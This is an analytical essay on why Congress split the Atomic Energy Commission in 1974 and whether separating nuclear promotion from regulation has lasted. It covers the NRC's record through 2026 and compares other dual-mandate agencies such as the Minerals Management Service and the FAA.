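President Nixon began trying to reorganize the government's energy work in January 1971. He first proposed a large Department of Natural Resources, because several agencies each dealt with a single fuel and none was responsible for energy as a whole. Reactor safety was not among his reasons. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the report that accompanied the Senate's version of the later bill, the new department would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's research, but the AEC would have kept its identity and its operating functions, including licensing. Congress did not enact the plan.

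In a new proposal on June 29, 1973, Nixon called for an Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) that would absorb the AEC's laboratories and the Interior Department's research on coal and other fuels. A separate five-member commission would take over reactor licensing. Nixon made this proposal more than three months before Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States in October 1973, so the embargo can't have caused the plan to split the AEC.

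The crisis made the plan urgent, but Nixon's proposal still included a natural resources department, which many in Congress disliked. On November 7 he asked Congress in a televised address to consider ERDA on its own, as a step towards national self-sufficiency in energy. The administration then sent Congress a bill that would create only ERDA and the new nuclear commission.

Congress could not have created ERDA without breaking up the AEC. The Senate committee estimated that the AEC would supply about 90 per cent of ERDA's budget and 84 per cent of its permanent staff. If the licensing staff had moved to ERDA too, the government would have recreated the old conflict in a larger agency.

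### How much weight each motive had

Congress split the AEC to pool energy research and to end the agency's conflict of interest in both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The documents consistently put the energy reason first. The Senate committee began its summary with the "fragmented and uncoordinated" state of energy research and the need to upgrade nuclear regulation. It named the separation of regulation from promotion only at the end, as an "additional purpose" in response to growing criticism of the AEC.

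The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974) puts energy development before the separation of regulation. Its declaration of purpose opens with the need to develop all energy sources, strengthen the economy and make the country self-sufficient. Congress then found it necessary to create the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). In one sentence, it also found it "in the public interest" to separate licensing and regulation from the AEC's other functions. Congress gave no reason for the separation and did not mention a conflict of interest.

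The day before President Ford signed the bill, the budget office sent him a memorandum that also listed energy research ahead of the separation, which it called "a reform long sought by many groups". The memorandum is in the White House file *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), along with a draft of Ford's signing statement that sets out eight research missions for ERDA and gives the new regulator two paragraphs near the end. The budget office expected ERDA to have about $4.2 billion and 7,100 employees in its first year, compared with $140 million and 1,900 for the regulator. These figures are poor evidence of motive because weapons work alone accounted for over a third of ERDA's money, and licensing reactors costs far less than designing them.

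The Senate committee took the regulator more seriously than the order of its summary suggests, and spent about seven pages justifying it and nine justifying ERDA. It described the AEC's regulatory division as "weak and undernourished". In 1969 regulation received $9 million, 3.8 per cent of what the AEC spent on regulation and civilian reactor development together. By 1974 it received $54 million, or 14 per cent. The division was growing quickly, but the committee was looking ahead to the AEC's forecast that the country, which then had 43 reactors, would have about 1,000 by 2000.

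The committee also rewrote the administration's proposal. As introduced, the bill would have renamed what remained of the AEC, kept its regulatory division as it was and let the sitting commissioners stay on without being confirmed again by the Senate. The committee required confirmation, limited the number of commissioners from any one party and gave the regulator its own research managers. Congress could have pooled energy research without any of these changes, so they are the best evidence that the conflict of interest mattered to the people who wrote the law.

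### What the Act did

House and Senate conferees filed their agreed text on October 8, 1974. The House passed it on October 9, the Senate on October 10, and President Ford signed it on October 11. The Act abolished the AEC. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the start of both successor agencies to January 19, 1975.

The NRC received all the AEC's licensing and related regulatory functions. The president appoints its five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president chooses the chairman and can demote them at any time, but can remove a member from the commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

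Congress set up three offices below the commissioners:

- The Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation licenses reactors and reviews their safety.
- The Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards regulates the processing and transport of nuclear materials, and guards against theft and sabotage.
- The Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research carries out or commissions the studies that the commission needs for its licensing and other regulatory work.

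The director of each office may report directly to the commissioners. Under the old arrangement, the staff reported to them through a single director of regulation. The commissioners needed him because developing reactors took up so much of their time, and the Senate committee reasoned that commissioners who only regulated would not need such a director.

The research office addressed the regulators' dependence on the promoters for evidence, a weakness that the cooling dispute had exposed. The Senate committee called it the first in-house research capability federal nuclear regulators had that was independent of the programmes promoting the industry. The independence was incomplete because the large laboratories went to ERDA. Congress tried to make up for this by ordering ERDA to cooperate with the NRC, do research for it at the NRC's expense, and let NRC staff into ERDA's facilities.

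The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) had a single administrator and six assistant administrators, one each for nuclear energy, fossil fuels, solar and geothermal energy, conservation, environment and safety, and national security. Environmental groups had warned the Senate that an agency staffed mostly from the AEC would favour nuclear power, and Congress added a statement that it intended ERDA to develop "all possible sources of energy".

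The split was only partial. The NRC could license ERDA's new demonstration reactors, including breeders, when they supplied an electric utility or tested a design for commercial use, and it could license certain storage facilities for highly radioactive waste. ERDA remained responsible for the safety of its other facilities, including the weapons plants, so one agency still both ran them and judged their safety.

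### Doubts about the new regulator

The NRC inherited the staff, rules and much of the leadership of the AEC's regulatory division. Its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner since 1973. Gross, writing in the NRC's second year, records that Anders had played a major part in promoting plutonium-fuelled reactors, and asks whether Congress had done more than redraw the organisation chart. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists had raised the same doubt with the Senate before the Act passed.

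The objection about staff was the weaker one. Some of the AEC's regulators had pressed for stricter cooling rules, and their main obstacles were the commissioners above them and a lack of test results. Moving such people to an agency that did not promote reactors could well change what they were able to do.

Gross's objection about procedure was stronger, because the Act did not change the hearings that intervenors had called a stacked deck. The Senate had tried to make them fairer. An amendment by Senator Edward Kennedy would have let the NRC pay the reasonable costs of intervenors who needed the money and contributed to the hearing. Another, by Senator Lee Metcalf, would have given intervenors technical studies and advice from the NRC's experts.

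The House negotiators insisted on dropping both. Representative Chet Holifield, the bill's sponsor, said that licensing took eight to ten years and that the Metcalf amendment would cause further delay. The evidence that intervenors caused much delay was poor. A Federal Power Commission survey of 28 nuclear plants due to open in 1973 attributed a total of nine months of delay across all the plants to legal challenges, 84 months to poor labour productivity and 68 to late equipment. Still, the senators gave way because they wanted to pass the bill before the recess, though Metcalf refused to sign the conference report.

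Congress also weakened other safeguards. The Senate committee had wanted the NRC to tell the public about a serious incident within five days, but the final law allowed fifteen. The committee had also proposed both criminal and civil penalties for managers who hid a dangerous defect, and the final law kept only the civil ones. The Act seems to have been drafted in some haste, since one section still calls the regulator the Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission, the name the Senate had proposed.

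John Palfrey had predicted the AEC's conflicting duties in 1956, but by 1974 the reformers did not impress him. He thought that some nuclear critics now cared less about making reactors safe than about obstructing them, and he noted that the split had the political advantage of helping to defuse their attacks. He and Gross disagreed about the critics, but both saw that Congress might have split the agency to gain public confidence as well as to improve safety.

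### Why the split succeeded

Congress split the AEC in 1974 because the same bill could separate promotion from regulation and pool energy research. Neither aim had been enough on its own. People had objected to the AEC's two jobs almost from the start, but their objections had led only to partial reforms in 1957 and 1961. Nixon's 1971 plan to pool energy research would have left the AEC both promoting and regulating.

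Presenting the split as energy policy won support from people who would not have voted to punish the AEC. Holifield, who had long been impatient for more reactors, sponsored the bill. The AEC's chairman testified for it, and the agency recommended that Ford sign it. The people in the AEC who promoted nuclear power were giving up little, since their laboratories and budgets went to a new agency that the president had promised ten billion dollars over five years.

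Nuclear bills normally went to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but the Senate treated the bill to split the Commission as a reorganisation of government and sent it to the Committee on Government Operations. That committee heard Daniel Ford, environmental groups and lawyers for intervenors, then recalled Dixy Lee Ray, the Commission's chairman, to answer them. It took suggestions from both sides when it rewrote the bill's provisions for the new regulator.

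By 1974, critics of the AEC had won a court judgment against it in Calvert Cliffs, and the hearing on emergency cooling had given them testimony from the agency's own scientists. The Senate committee named emergency cooling as one of two key areas for the new director of reactor safety, though it did not say that the hearing had persuaded it to split the agency.

It also helped that a statute had given the AEC both jobs. In court, opponents of a plant had to show that the conflict had affected a particular decision. In a 1975 case from North Carolina, the appeals court in Washington accepted that the AEC's promotional role might have created a conflict, but found nothing in the record to show that it had biased the agency's judgement. Congress, by contrast, could take the promotional duty away from the regulator without deciding whether it had ever influenced a commissioner.

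## Has the separation of nuclear promotion and regulation lasted?

On March 28, 1979, four years after the NRC took over reactor licensing, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Both the equipment and the emergency response had failed, but the effects on public health were very minor. President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to find out what had gone wrong at the plant and at the regulator.

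The Kemeny Commission's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979) found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, particularly among "key officers below the top", and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. In 1974, the concern that the NRC would inherit the AEC's staff had seemed one of the weaker objections to splitting the AEC, but this finding strengthened it.

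Several of the investigators' examples resemble the AEC's habit of licensing first and settling safety questions later. Applicants had to analyse accidents in which one system failed, but not accidents like Three Mile Island, where two failed independently. The NRC could call a problem that affected many plants "generic" and license each plant without solving it, and no strict procedure required a solution. The NRC was also reluctant to apply new standards to old plants, which the investigators attributed to "the old AEC attitude". The damaged reactor had held its operating licence for 13 months before the accident, but some safety issues were still open and two NRC offices shared responsibility for it.

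The same chapter contains plenty of evidence of ordinary bad management. The commissioners were unsure what their job was, and the inspectors' manual was so long that many inspectors did not understand it. GAO, Congress's auditor, reached a similar view in *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980* (1980), which called the NRC's first five years complacent and blamed the commissioners for setting no measurable goals and giving little direction. A regulator that had never promoted anything could fail in these ways. The Kemeny investigators made a good case that the promotional outlook had survived, but a weaker one that it explains the NRC's failures.

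The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* recommended, among other remedies, replacing the NRC's five-member commission with a single administrator from outside the agency, whom the president could remove at will. Carter and Congress kept the five commissioners. The White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980) instead clarified the chairman's role as principal executive officer. The NRC also stationed its own inspectors at the plants. According to its own records from the period, it had filled 94 per cent of the planned posts by December 1980.

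The investigators also wanted to strengthen the ACRS, the outside experts whose doubts about the Fermi reactor the AEC had overridden. They proposed letting the committee start the process of making a new safety rule. The NRC gave it only the right to recommend a rule and get an answer within 90 days.

### Whether the NRC became too cautious

Critics later complained that separating regulation from promotion had made the regulator too cautious. An agency responsible only for preventing accidents is blamed when a reactor fails, but not when a reactor is never built and a utility burns coal instead. It therefore has a reason to keep adding requirements and little reason to consider what they cost. The AEC's duty to promote nuclear power did harm, but it had at least made the commissioners think about the benefits.

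The critics cite the reaction to Three Mile Island as one example. In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney objects that the official inquiries assumed that an accident with no detectable radiation harm to the public was intolerable. On that view, the country responded to a costly industrial failure as if it were a public health disaster.

Critics most often cite a figure from Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, at 81 power plants. Since 1978, according to the order, the NRC has authorised "only a fraction" of that number. ProPublica, in a 2026 investigation critical of the order, counts only three reactors completed in the past 25 years.

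The drop is real, but its timing doesn't fit the separation of promotion and regulation very well. The NRC opened in January 1975, so the order's productive period includes about four years of the new regulator's work. The count is of permits granted, so it would also fall if fewer companies applied to build plants. To prove that the NRC caused the drop, critics would need to show that it refused many sound applications, or that companies gave up because of its demands.

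Defenders of the NRC have other explanations. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had planned for, and they cancelled many orders. ProPublica reports that some experts blame the difficulty of financing multibillion-dollar projects and uncertainty about obtaining and disposing of nuclear fuel. In the survey of plants due to open in 1973, poor labour productivity and late equipment accounted for far more delay than legal challenges. More recently, the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received their licences in 2012 but entered service only in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than twice the original estimate. The wait for a licence can't explain the time after 2012, although safety rules also add cost and time during construction.

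The critics have better evidence on speed. A law firm's account of the NRC's annual conference in March 2026, published by Mondaq, lists several reactor and fuel applications that the NRC decided faster than expected in 2025. It did so under the existing rules, so some earlier reviews had probably taken longer than safety required. This supports the criticism that the NRC had been too slow, but it also weakens the claim that Congress or the president had to rewrite the rules to speed up decisions.

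### New instructions from Congress and the president

Congress accepted the complaint about caution before the second Trump administration did. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) summarises the ADVANCE Act of 2024 as an effort to modernise licensing and encourage the deployment of advanced reactors. The Act also required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that the agency would regulate efficiently without unnecessarily limiting the civilian use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

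This was much milder than the AEC's duty under the 1954 Act to "encourage widespread participation" in atomic energy. The NRC only had to avoid putting needless obstacles in the way of reactors, not seek more of them. Still, the mission of a pure safety agency now indirectly included the technology's success.

President Trump went further when he signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) lists the aims as less dependence on foreign technology, fewer regulatory barriers and support for "our domestic nuclear industry". The order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations, with a focus on balancing safety against nuclear energy's benefits to the economy and national security. It also required the NRC to decide on applications to build and operate new reactors within 18 months,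 and on applications to keep existing reactors running within one year.

The Kemeny investigators had also considered this balance, and wanted a presumption in favour of any safety improvement unless its costs clearly outweighed its benefits. The order reflects the view that decades of such presumptions had gone too far.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 still separates licensing from development, and an executive order cannot amend it. But an official instruction can also create a dual mandate. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. If that is a fair reading, the NRC now has a version of the AEC's two jobs, though a later president could withdraw the instruction without Congress.

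Artificial intelligence matters here mainly as a reason to move quickly. The order lists it with quantum computing and traditional manufacturing among the industries that nuclear energy could power, but ProPublica describes the wish to power AI as the main force behind the administration's changes. Trump wants 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the present amount, and nuclear plants suit data centres because both run day and night. Growing demand is a good reason to make decisions quickly, but it has no bearing on whether a particular reactor is safe.

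### Dismissals, departures and inspections

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had spoken out about the importance of the NRC's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. The 1974 Act allows removal only for failings such as neglect of duty, but according to ProPublica the president's team said organisations are more effective when leaders are "rowing in the same direction". The White House press office later said the president can fire commissioners like any other appointee.

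A president's power to remove the head of a safety agency need not serve promotion. The Kemeny investigators recommended it because they wanted someone to be accountable for safety. Hanson's dismissal looks like a move towards promotion because, in explaining it, the administration said it wanted everyone rowing in the same direction, and that direction was towards more reactors, sooner.

ProPublica's analysis of staffing data found that more than 400 people had left the NRC since Trump took office. The losses were heaviest among long-serving staff and in the teams that handle the safety of reactors and nuclear materials. The agency took on almost 350 people during President Biden's final year in office, but only about 60 during Trump's first year back. The order also told the NRC to cut staff, so it has to meet tighter deadlines with fewer experienced reviewers. Some of those who left may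 have done so for reasons unconnected with nuclear policy, such as the early retirement offers made to many federal workers.

Seth Cohen, a lawyer who entered government through Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, told a meeting of Department of Energy officials in 2025 to assume that the NRC would "do whatever we tell the NRC to do". The Energy Department later made him its chief counsel for nuclear policy. He handed out hats from Valar Atomics, a reactor start-up, at the NRC's offices. His remark is good evidence of what one influential official expected, but it does not show that the NRC's reviewers obeyed him.

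There are also signs of industry influence. ProPublica reports that Marc Andreessen helped choose staff for the new administration, and that Peter Thiel vetted at least one candidate for the Department of Energy's nuclear office. Both men have investments in nuclear energy. A case for regulatory capture needs this sort of evidence, but the vetting ProPublica describes was for the department that promotes reactors, not the agency that licenses them. The president also wanted more reactors himself. Promotional drift is therefore easier to establish than capture.

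The staff shortage matters for plants that are already running. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) described an internal NRC proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 per cent. Hours would fall by 56 per cent for emergency preparedness, 48 per cent for security, 38 per cent for radiation protection and 30 per cent for reactor safety. The inspectors stationed at each plant would stay. The commissioners had not voted on the plan when Nilsen reported it in March 2026.

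Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the NRC's reactor office, defended the cuts by saying that these inspections find few problems because the companies have good practices. That is a reasonable argument, but a low number of findings could mean either that plants need less inspection or that inspection keeps them careful. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed, but did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, said that the agency had long debated such cuts and that they were not bad in themselves, but that the NRC would have to check afterwards whether it had been right.

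### The rules of 2026

The order's 18 months ran out on November 23, 2026. By then the NRC had published several changes, but the most ambitious parts of the programme were slower. In March the agency still planned to finalise its new regulations in late 2026 and take the first applications under them at the start of 2027. On July 1 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of how companies site, license, build, operate and close reactors. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called it possibly the most consequential in a generation. Another broad proposal followed in September.

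A final rule on licensing hearings applies to contested cases that the NRC announces from December 3, 2026. It sorts cases into three tracks by complexity and sets deadlines for the presiding officials. Most new reactors without a previously approved design fall under the slowest track, which usually has an 18-month schedule. The National Law Review's *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Final Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2026) also describes two proposals that the NRC withdrew. One would have limited representation by people who are not lawyers, and the other would have made opponents argue the merits of an objection before the NRC had agreed to hear it. Both would have hurt citizens' groups with little money, so by withdrawing them the agency did respond to criticism.

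The final version still gives opponents less access to documents than the old rules did. NRC staff no longer have to produce a hearing file, and the other parties may withhold nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications. Parties commonly withheld these already, so the second change may make little practical difference. But the emergency-cooling hearing of 1972–73 was effective largely because Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall had internal memos to question witnesses about.

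The change to the ACRS is easier to compare with earlier reforms. The order required the NRC to cut the committee to the legal minimum, and on November 17 the NRC published a rule to do so. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The NRC would no longer have to send it licence renewal applications, and the committee would no longer regularly review the agency's safety research. It would also lose the right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by December 17, 2026.

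The new rule partly agrees with the Kemeny recommendations, which would have freed the committee from reviewing every licence application. The committee's nine experts can probably do more good on an untried design than on a routine renewal, and its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule. But the Kemeny investigators wanted to relieve the committee of routine work so that it could raise problems on its own initiative, and the rule takes away its formal means of doing that. The commissioners can still ask it for a study, so the experts will depend more on what the commissioners want to know.

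In November the House of Representatives also passed bills that would put some of these changes into law, and one that would drop the mandatory public hearing for certain applications when no affected party asks for one. Congress had added that safeguard after the Fermi dispute. Another bill, passed by 394 votes to 3, would let companies start building uranium enrichment plants at their own risk before they have a licence. The Supreme Court accepted the same reasoning about risk in the Fermi case, and the dissenters' worry that a finished plant would be hard to refuse applies here too.

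### The Department of Energy approves reactors again

Trump's orders of May 2025 also told the Department of Energy to set up a way for companies to test new reactor designs under the department's own authorisation. The department inherited the AEC's development work through ERDA and is now supposed to help quadruple nuclear output. For these test reactors, it therefore both promotes the technology and judges whether it is safe enough to switch on. At the 2025 meeting where Cohen spoke about the NRC, staff asked about radiation exposure near test sites. Cohen answered that perhaps 70 people lived near the one in Utah.

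The 1974 Act left the department's predecessor in charge of safety at many of its own facilities, so this is partly an extension of an old exception. But the Act also gave the NRC authority over new demonstration reactors that test a design for commercial use. Which agency has authority over a company's reactor therefore depends largely on whether it counts as research or as a commercial demonstration. The NRC's final rule on the subject, dated October 2026, calls the reactors that the department authorises "demonstration reactors".

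That rule makes the department's decisions matter beyond the test sites, because companies applying for a commercial licence can now use analyses and data from reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. In *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the NRC described it as the first major change to its reactor regulations finalised under the order. Applicants must still show that the commercial plant meets NRC requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Final guidance for such applications took effect on November 23.

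A regulator with test results from a working reactor is in a better position than the AEC was over the Fermi permit or emergency cooling. But regulators could again depend on the promoters for evidence, as they did when the AEC's development division ran safety research, and the promoters could be slow to share bad results. The House had a similar concern when it passed a bill on November 11 requiring the department to disclose more about the nuclear facilities it authorises.

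### Independence and isolation

Ho Nieh, who became the NRC's chairman in January 2026, rejects the charge that the agency has given up its independence. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said at an energy conference in June, as Acharya reported in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (2026). Bradley Crowell, a commissioner appointed by President Biden, had used the same phrase in March. Nieh said the NRC shared the administration's aim of faster licensing because the country needed more power, but that its safety mission was intact.

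Nieh has a point, because no regulator is independent of the law or of the country's energy policy, and a safe reactor does no good while it waits years for a licence. But former officials and outside critics worry specifically about the White House's influence over the NRC. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told Nilsen that the United States no longer has an independent regulator. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that Trump's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Nilsen also reports that the White House budget office can now review and approve reactor safety rules. The White House has also set a target for new reactors and fired a commissioner who defended the agency's independence, so a commissioner who wants to refuse an application has to consider the White House's reaction as well as the engineering.

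Nieh has also said that success for the NRC means "shovels in the ground", or construction starting on projects it has licensed. By that measure, a justified refusal to license a project would not count as a success.

On November 30 the NRC licensed a laser enrichment plant in Kentucky two months ahead of schedule, according to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026). That autumn it also extended its review of another enrichment plant, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until June 2027. The extension suggests that NRC staff can still take more time when they need it, but the commissioners did not refuse a project that the president wanted in either case.

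## Do agencies with two mandates regulate worse in general?

The AEC might have been a special case. It grew out of a weapons programme, and for most of its life it answered to one committee of Congress that wanted reactors built. If dual mandates weaken regulation in general, the effect should also appear in agencies that regulate other things, including those that never had a scandal.

### Why an agency might neglect one of its jobs

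Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, uses the economics of delegation to explain why an agency might neglect one of its jobs. He treats Congress as an employer and the agency as its employee. Congress rewards the agency with money and new powers, and punishes it with budget cuts and unpleasant hearings. Some of the agency's jobs compete, so that work on one makes another harder, and Congress can measure success at some jobs much better than at others. When two jobs compete and Congress can measure only one of them well, Biber expects the agency to do too much of that one and too little of the other.

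Officials with two jobs neglect the one that is hard to measure because nobody can tell when they have done it well. This can happen even when no company has captured the agency and officials want exactly what Congress wants.

The AEC's progress in promoting nuclear power was easier to measure than its success in overseeing safety. Anyone could count the reactors under construction in 1970, but a year without an accident might mean either that the plants were safe or that the industry had been lucky.

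Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which Congress founded to protect watersheds and produce timber. Congress added wildlife, recreation and scenery to its duties in 1960 and 1976, but logging in the national forests still reached record levels in the 1980s. Managers could judge a forester by the timber quota, but had no comparable number for scenery. When biologists warned in the 1970s that logging old forests might harm the spotted owl, the service was slow to collect information about the bird.

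The timber industry also had support in Congress. Members from logging states were over-represented on the subcommittees that funded the service, and they pressed it to cut more timber. Biber treats this pressure as a separate cause, outside his theory. In practice the two causes are hard to separate, because a goal with organised supporters usually has someone counting the results.

The theory does not imply that regulation must be the job that suffers. A fatal accident is also easy to notice, so an agency with both jobs could become too cautious, as critics say the NRC did. Data are needed to determine whether mixed agencies do regulate worse.

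### Scores for 144 agencies

The broadest test is Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2012), a Harvard thesis that he later developed into a book. Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office graded nearly every federal programme on its purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results score, which measures how far a programme met its goals on a scale from 0 to 100. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged the scores for each agency, weighted by programme funding. An agency counted as a mixed regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

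| Type of agency | Number | Average results score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The 106 agencies that were not mixed averaged 56.9, nine points more than the mixed regulators. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

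Mixed regulators might have scored badly for other reasons, such as small budgets or a political outlook that the Bush administration disliked. To allow for this, Carrigan estimated an equation of the form

score = a + b × mixed + c × political leaning + d × log(funding),

where "mixed" is 1 for a mixed regulator and 0 for any other agency. He put b at −9.5, about 20 per cent of the average mixed regulator's score. The standard error was 3.6, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 17 points. The estimate was again −9.5 when he dropped political leaning and compared agencies only with others in the same government department.

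An agency with a markedly more conservative reputation (roughly the difference between the Labor and Interior departments) scored about 11 points higher, a larger effect than that of being mixed. The budget office's grades were therefore not neutral, although Carrigan's equation adjusts for this bias.

Within the mixed agencies, regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and other programmes 48.2, so the agencies did both jobs about equally badly. Carrigan concludes that this contradicts the usual account, in which an agency sacrifices regulation to its other work.

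That conclusion is too strong, because the scores record whether programmes met the goals that officials had set and could assess. If Biber is right, agencies neglect the goals that nobody can assess well, so the neglect might never have affected the scores. A reactor regulator could meet its target for finishing reviews on time and still have weak standards. The Cato Institute, in a review of Carrigan's book, objected that a heavy-handed regulator that efficiently destroyed an industry might also score well. Carrigan set out to compare agencies' performance, not to judge the quality of their rules.

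His category is also much wider than a dual mandate. His mixed agencies include those that regulate one activity and pay grants for an unrelated one, even when they have no duty to promote what they regulate. His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), comes closer to the AEC's situation. He found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. Staff at agencies that had to both support and restrain the same target were less certain about their agency's priorities, which helped explain the poor results.

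Confusion among staff is only part of the explanation, though. In his thesis, Carrigan used a survey of federal employees to measure how well they understood the connection between their work and their agency's goals. Mixed regulators did slightly worse on this measure, as the table shows. But when he compared agencies whose staff were equally clear about their goals, mixed regulators still scored significantly lower.

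None of this shows what would happen if Congress split a mixed agency, because Carrigan compared different agencies and did not follow any of them through a split. Legislators may give several jobs to one agency because the jobs are closely connected and hard to do, in which case two agencies would find them hard too. Carrigan did consider that Congress might already have broken up the worst mixed agencies. The ones left in his data would then look better than mixed agencies really are, and the true gap would be larger than his estimate.

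### What a split costs

In *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), Carrigan uses a formal model to show that keeping competing missions in one agency can be better than separating them when the daily work behind both depends on the same information and people. The drawback is that staff will be less sure of their priorities.

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, both sets interest rates and supervises banks. After the financial crisis, critics said that its responsibility for interest rates had made it a poor supervisor. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, defended the combination at a congressional hearing in March 2010. The Fed's defenders argued that supervising banks gave it data it needed to set monetary policy. Congress left bank supervision with the Fed, but added a vice chairman to take charge of it and moved consumer protection to a new bureau.

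Biber also thinks that splitting an agency is of "quite limited" use. He writes that it would be "just plain silly" to put separate agencies in charge of logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land, because they would need another agency to settle their disputes, and that agency would have the same conflicting goals. He mentions that Congress did split the AEC. Its two jobs were easier to separate than logging and recreation, since one office can design a reactor and another can check the design. On his theory, the split helps because the staff responsible for a job that is hard to measure no longer have one that is easier to measure to favor instead.

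### Offshore oil

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, regulated the safety of offshore drilling. It also sold drilling leases and collected the government's revenue from oil and gas. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and the well spilled several million barrels of oil. About a month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would break up the agency because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". A separate revenue office was running by October 2010. A year later the department divided the remaining work between a bureau for leasing and development and a bureau for safety and environmental enforcement.

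Carrigan disputes the explanation behind this reform. He found little sign that collecting revenue had weakened safety regulation, because the agency had kept revenue and safety staff firmly apart from the beginning. Leasing and safety staff did work closely together, and he accepts that this made it possible for development to take priority over safety. But the department had created the Minerals Management Service to fix the problems of an earlier separation. Before 1982, two other agencies in the department, the Bureau of Land Management and the Geological Survey, had shared the offshore work and failed to coordinate it.

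Carrigan argues that the agency favoured drilling mainly because politicians and the public wanted more of it. If he is right, the split addressed the wrong cause, since all the new bodies stayed inside the Interior Department and a secretary who wanted more oil could still put pressure on the safety bureau. But his explanation is compatible with Salazar's, because political pressure for drilling probably has more effect on safety staff who share an agency, and often a daily routine, with the people selling the leases.

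### Aviation

Congress took a different approach with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), keeping the agency whole but changing its instructions. The 1958 law that created the agency told it both to regulate air safety and to promote civil aviation. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* connects the change to the crash of ValuJet Flight 592 in May 1996, after which critics attacked the FAA for having both duties. That October, Congress passed an act with a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate".

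The section did less than its heading suggests. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Air Commerce and Safety*, Congress inserted the words "safety of" before "air commerce" in the title of the provision on promotion. Under the provision itself, which Biber quotes, the FAA still had to encourage "the development of civil aeronautics". The U.S. Code (2011) made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce but kept "encouraging and developing" on the same list of things for the FAA to consider.

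Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed each aircraft's nose down. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of its certification work, and a House committee concluded in 2020 that the agency had delegated too much. Defenders of the system answered that the FAA had delegated such work for decades and could not employ enough engineers to check everything itself.

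This dispute is mostly about the FAA's dependence on the company it regulated. Even if the law had mentioned only safety, Boeing's engineers would still have judged Boeing's aircraft unless Congress also paid for more government engineers. The MAX case is therefore weak evidence that the FAA's remaining promotional duty did harm. It is also weak evidence that removing such a duty is useless, because Congress never fully removed it.

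### Japan and the rule on separation

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, did not have to promote nuclear power itself. But it was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and answered to it, and the ministry promoted nuclear power.

An international treaty already applied to this arrangement. Governments drew up the Convention on Nuclear Safety between 1992 and 1994, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It came into force on October 24, 1996, according to the IAEA, and Japan was a member from the start. Article 8 requires each country to take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of its regulator and those of any other body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy", and to give the regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff (text in IFRC 2020).

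The rule requires "effective" separation of functions but does not require the regulator to be outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power, so a government could argue that a distinct agency inside that ministry is separate enough. But it would be hard to call that separation effective, since a minister who wants reactors running can influence the budget and careers of everyone below.

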